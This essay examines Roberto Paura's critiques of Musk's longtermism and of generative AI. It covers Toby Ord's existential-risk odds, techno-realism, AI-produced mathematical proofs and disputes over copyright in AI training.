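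Chiusi describes Musk's outlook as "technological solutionism", a term from the critic Evgeny Morozov for treating human problems as if engineers could calculate the answers. Other technology executives share this outlook, but according to Chiusi, Musk differs from them in being a longtermist. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future of humanity is a key moral priority. In *Save the Children's Children*, Baggini reports that the philosopher William MacAskill derives it from three claims: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and people today can improve their lives. Paura words the conclusion more strongly, making humanity's long-term survival *the* fundamental moral goal, whereas MacAskill's definition leaves room for others.

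Paura mainly objects to how longtermists rank disasters. He says they will always put a risk that could kill everyone ahead of one that could kill 99 per cent of people, and so rank asteroids above climate change, although climate change is far more probable.

Longtermists think extinction is much worse than a disaster with survivors, because survivors might rebuild. With about 8 billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would take 7.9 billion lives. Extinction would also prevent all later lives, which Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates at around 100 trillion if humanity stays on Earth. Counting all lives equally, and assuming that the survivors recover, extinction would be more than 12,000 times worse. But it is too strong to say that longtermists must always put preventing extinction first, because they should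 still work on the lesser disaster first if it were 20,000 times more likely and just as easy to prevent.

The claim becomes nearly true if the imagined future is big enough. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, Newberry's figure grows ten-trillion-fold, and then hardly any difference in probability could outweigh the harm of extinction. A critic can reasonably object to basing current government policy on a guess about space settlement.

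### Checking the odds

Paura admits that the longtermist ranking isn't so clear-cut. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of cutting carbon emissions, and the philosopher Toby Ord rates climate change as a much greater existential risk than asteroids in *The Precipice* (2020), another founding text of longtermism. Two of the three estimates for the coming century that Paura quotes from Ord match Ord's main table.

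| Risk | Odds in Paura's review | Ord's odds of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The figure of 1 in 150 million comes from elsewhere in Ord's book. According to Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021), it is Ord's estimate of the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, will hit Earth in the next hundred years. It leaves out comets and smaller asteroids, and people might survive such a collision. The mistake is easy to make, and Newberry also describes the figure at one point as the odds of an impact that leads to extinction. With the correct figure, Ord rates climate change as 1,000 times riskier than impacts, instead of 150,000 times, so Paura's point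 still holds.

The odds of an asteroid strike are also low partly because people worried enough about one to search for asteroids. Before astronomers began tracking large asteroids in the 1990s, the best estimate for a strike by one of that size was about 1 in 1.5 million per century. Newberry calculates that the search cost about $600 million, or roughly $31,600 per life expected to be saved, counting only people killed by a medium-sized impact and ignoring later generations. American agencies value a life at around $9 million, so the search was worth the money even without longtermist arguments, though the best charities can save a life for about $3,500.

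Ord's estimate for AI is much less secure than his estimate for asteroids, because astronomers can count craters and track orbits, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Ord says all his estimates are rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who writes as MichaelA questions whether even that margin is wide enough. MichaelA also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what the AI figure covers. It might include only a system that seizes control, or also people who misuse powerful AI and a slow transfer of power to machines.

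All these odds refer to the worst case. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), Ord accepts that climate change or nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending civilisation, and that such disasters are probably much more likely. Longtermists can therefore think climate change is terrible while ranking it below AI as an existential risk.

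Paura exaggerates when he says longtermists think going to Mars makes more sense than fighting climate change. That view is closer to Musk's than to the movement's. MichaelA lists the seven problems then recommended by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation popular with longtermists, and they include extreme climate change but not going to Mars.

Paura quotes Chiusi's complaint that Musk called for rules on AI and helped draft the Asilomar Principles, a list of broad commitments, but took no part in the debate over the European Union's AI law. Musk also did not join campaigns against biometric surveillance or discrimination by algorithms. This complaint is harder to answer, because someone who fears a future superintelligence could also have supported laws on existing systems.

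### Why he still defends the long term

In the review, Paura worries that Musk's critics, some of whom call longtermism a millenarian sect or the world's most dangerous secular creed, will reject all long-term thinking along with it. In 2013 an Oxford commission that included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, published *Now for the Long Term*, which called for institutions that plan further ahead. Paura asks whether the commission's members should count as extremists. Italy has also amended its constitution to protect the interests of future generations.

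Paura judges the problem of population decline separately from the people who raise it. Chiusi warns that a longtermist who values every potential person may soon oppose abortion. Paura doesn't dispute this, but says societies are still unprepared for ageing and shrinking populations. He also argues that a smaller population could do more damage to the planet, not less as many people expect, because birth rates tend to fall as incomes and consumption rise.

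He then defends concern about AI in the same way. Superintelligence "is not around the corner", he writes, and may never exist, but considering the risks of future AI does no harm if we don't neglect present problems. People had also dismissed Bill Gates's attempts to prepare for a pandemic as alarmism.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. Money, political attention and researchers' time are limited, and Paura offers no rule for dividing them. Longtermists compare how bad a problem is, how likely it is and how much extra effort would help, though their answer depends heavily on how they count future people. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* raises the question of whether people need to care about the unborn to want to save the world. If Ord's estimate for AI is right, they hardly need to, because many people alive today would be among the victims.

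People still make the argument Paura was answering. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group that Musk had helped fund, asked governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be reliable and controllable. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* (2025) reported more than 800 signatures, but warned that the appeal could distract from real problems by focusing on a future that still seemed extremely remote.

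Paura concludes that the real danger is leaving Musk free to define the long term. He argues that if everyone else retreats into the present, technology entrepreneurs will design futures to suit rich, white, Western men, and other people will have no alternative to the "extended present".

### Techno-realism

A few weeks later, Paura made the same complaint about the whole industry, warning in an interview that Big Tech might colonise the future. He and Danilo Zagaria spoke at the Teatro Miela in Trieste on 7 May 2023, under the title "Un altro futuro è possibile" ("Another future is possible"), according to SISSA's *Scienza e Virgola 2023* (2023). The interview mentioned the talk as upcoming, so it must have appeared shortly before that date.

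He explained the idea more fully in the interview with iGuzzini on 25 May, where he divided people who study the future into techno-optimists and techno-realists. Techno-optimists believe technology will eventually solve all of humanity's problems and bring abundance, perhaps even immortality. Techno-realists, among whom he places himself, doubt this and point to the enormous power concentrated in a few companies. When he says these companies want to "colonise the future", he means that their visions of it have become dominant and crowd out others. He denies being a Luddite and wants people to choose what technology is for.

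The division leaves out an important group that includes Ord and Rees. They think advanced technology may be powerful enough to destroy civilisation, so they are not optimists in Paura's sense, but corporate power isn't their main worry either. The two concerns overlap somewhat, because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a dystopia from which humanity can't recover, and a future permanently controlled by a few companies could be one.

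In 2023, Paura led a workshop for journalists with Marco Boscolo and Paola Govoni on how AI affects science communication, his own field. The workshop took place at CICAP Fest, a festival in Padua.

### Disappointment with generative AI

In the May 2023 interview, Paura said that technology typically grows exponentially, which makes its enormous impact on society predictable. Two years later he asked why AI didn't seem to be changing the world. In June 2025 he reviewed two books on AI and one on quantum computers in *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* ("The great (dis)illusion between AI and the next big thing"), and found that reality fell well short of the promises.

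He borrows much of his argument from the books. In the essay collection *AI & Conflicts 02*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli calls AI a tool that detects patterns beyond human skill, and denies that it is intelligent. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, and places words that people use in similar ways close together. Pasquinelli concludes that machine learning "never invents codes and worlds" and only reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data. He also warns of "algorithmic apophenia", which means mistaking chance correlations for real connections. The description of AI as "extractive" comes from the collection's editors, and another contributor, Domenico Quaranta, calls it a "plagiarist technology".

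Paura endorses these views and adds stronger ones. He calls generative AIs statistical variants of human beings that are only faster and make the same mistakes. He writes that they proved predictable and banal once the excitement passed, and that readers can recognise an AI-written text within a few lines. He interprets Pasquinelli as saying that generative algorithms can neither recognise nor produce anything new and unexpected. From this he infers that they have no real power to predict, at a time when spotting "weak signals", the faint early signs of a change, can be a matter of life and death.

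The business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote the second book, is more impressed. He says nobody fully knows how a system for predicting the next word acquired such extraordinary abilities. He calls AI the exact opposite of predictable and reliable, and says it can surprise its users with innovative solutions. Paura quotes this with approval to show that AI is untrustworthy, then says a page later that it is predictable and can't produce anything new. Paura may mean that AI's mistakes are unpredictable while its style is monotonous, but that doesn't explain the innovative solutions Mollick describes.

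He rejects Mollick's optimism about work. Mollick is glad that billions of people can use language models to become more productive and hand over dull tasks. Paura replies that they can only use the models, without seeing how they work. He overlooks models that anyone may download and modify, though few people have the skill or hardware to do so. He also objects that people are handing over their most creative activities, which is a fair challenge to Mollick, who asked ChatGPT for advice on writing his next chapter.

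### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers a hard test of the claim that AI can't produce anything new. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles made of many small constraints. Each constraint links two unknowns, so choosing a value for one fixes the other. In some puzzles a single solution meets almost all the constraints, and in others no solution meets more than a small fraction. The proof shows that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can do it reliably unless a large class of difficult problems can also be solved efficiently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof contains a completely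 new construction.

That contradicts Paura's claim as he stated it. Pasquinelli could reply that the proof obeys the existing rules of mathematics, so the AI didn't invent a new "code" or "world". But few human mathematicians have invented one either, and we don't call the rest incapable of producing anything new.

This test doesn't refute Paura's other complaints, because a proof is little evidence of whether AI writes dull prose or notices the first signs of a crisis. "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Researchers could test Paura's claim about prediction directly by asking AI systems to forecast coming events and calculating their Brier scores.

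His 2023 remark about superintelligence is harder to judge because it gives no date. Official expectations were changing even before his 2025 essay appeared. Legge Zero's *Pillola rossa o pillola blu?* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it the following year.

By late 2026 some people expected superintelligence itself soon. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and AI's advances in mathematics were a major reason for the change. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave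 about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If Paura only meant that superintelligence was more than two or three years away, he was right. He also suggested that it might never come, which now looks much less likely, though nobody can rule it out.

### Company power and copyright

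Much of Paura's case against the AI industry doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Companies trained their models on other people's writing and pictures, usually without asking or paying. He finds it ironic that artists who had spent years trying to move beyond copyright now defend it as their only protection, whereas in Frase's "rentism" copyright keeps the owners rich. His charge that companies often obtained the material fraudulently is too sweeping, but has some basis. In the month his essay appeared, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

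Paura's worry about concentrated power becomes stronger if he is wrong about the technology. His question of who chooses the goals matters much more if AI can solve problems that defeated experts for decades than if it is only a profitable way to produce banal text. A company that controlled such a machine could influence which diseases researchers study, which weapons governments build and who can afford the results.

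He comes close to this at the end of the 2025 essay. He says people built AIs to write texts and make pictures because they couldn't think of anything better, and he blames a culture that has lost its utopias. He adds that the unconscious aim of the modern economy is to replace human beings, which is an odd fear if the machines can't produce anything new. Paura promised to return to the subject, but it is unclear whether he has, or whether he wrote anything about AI in 2026.
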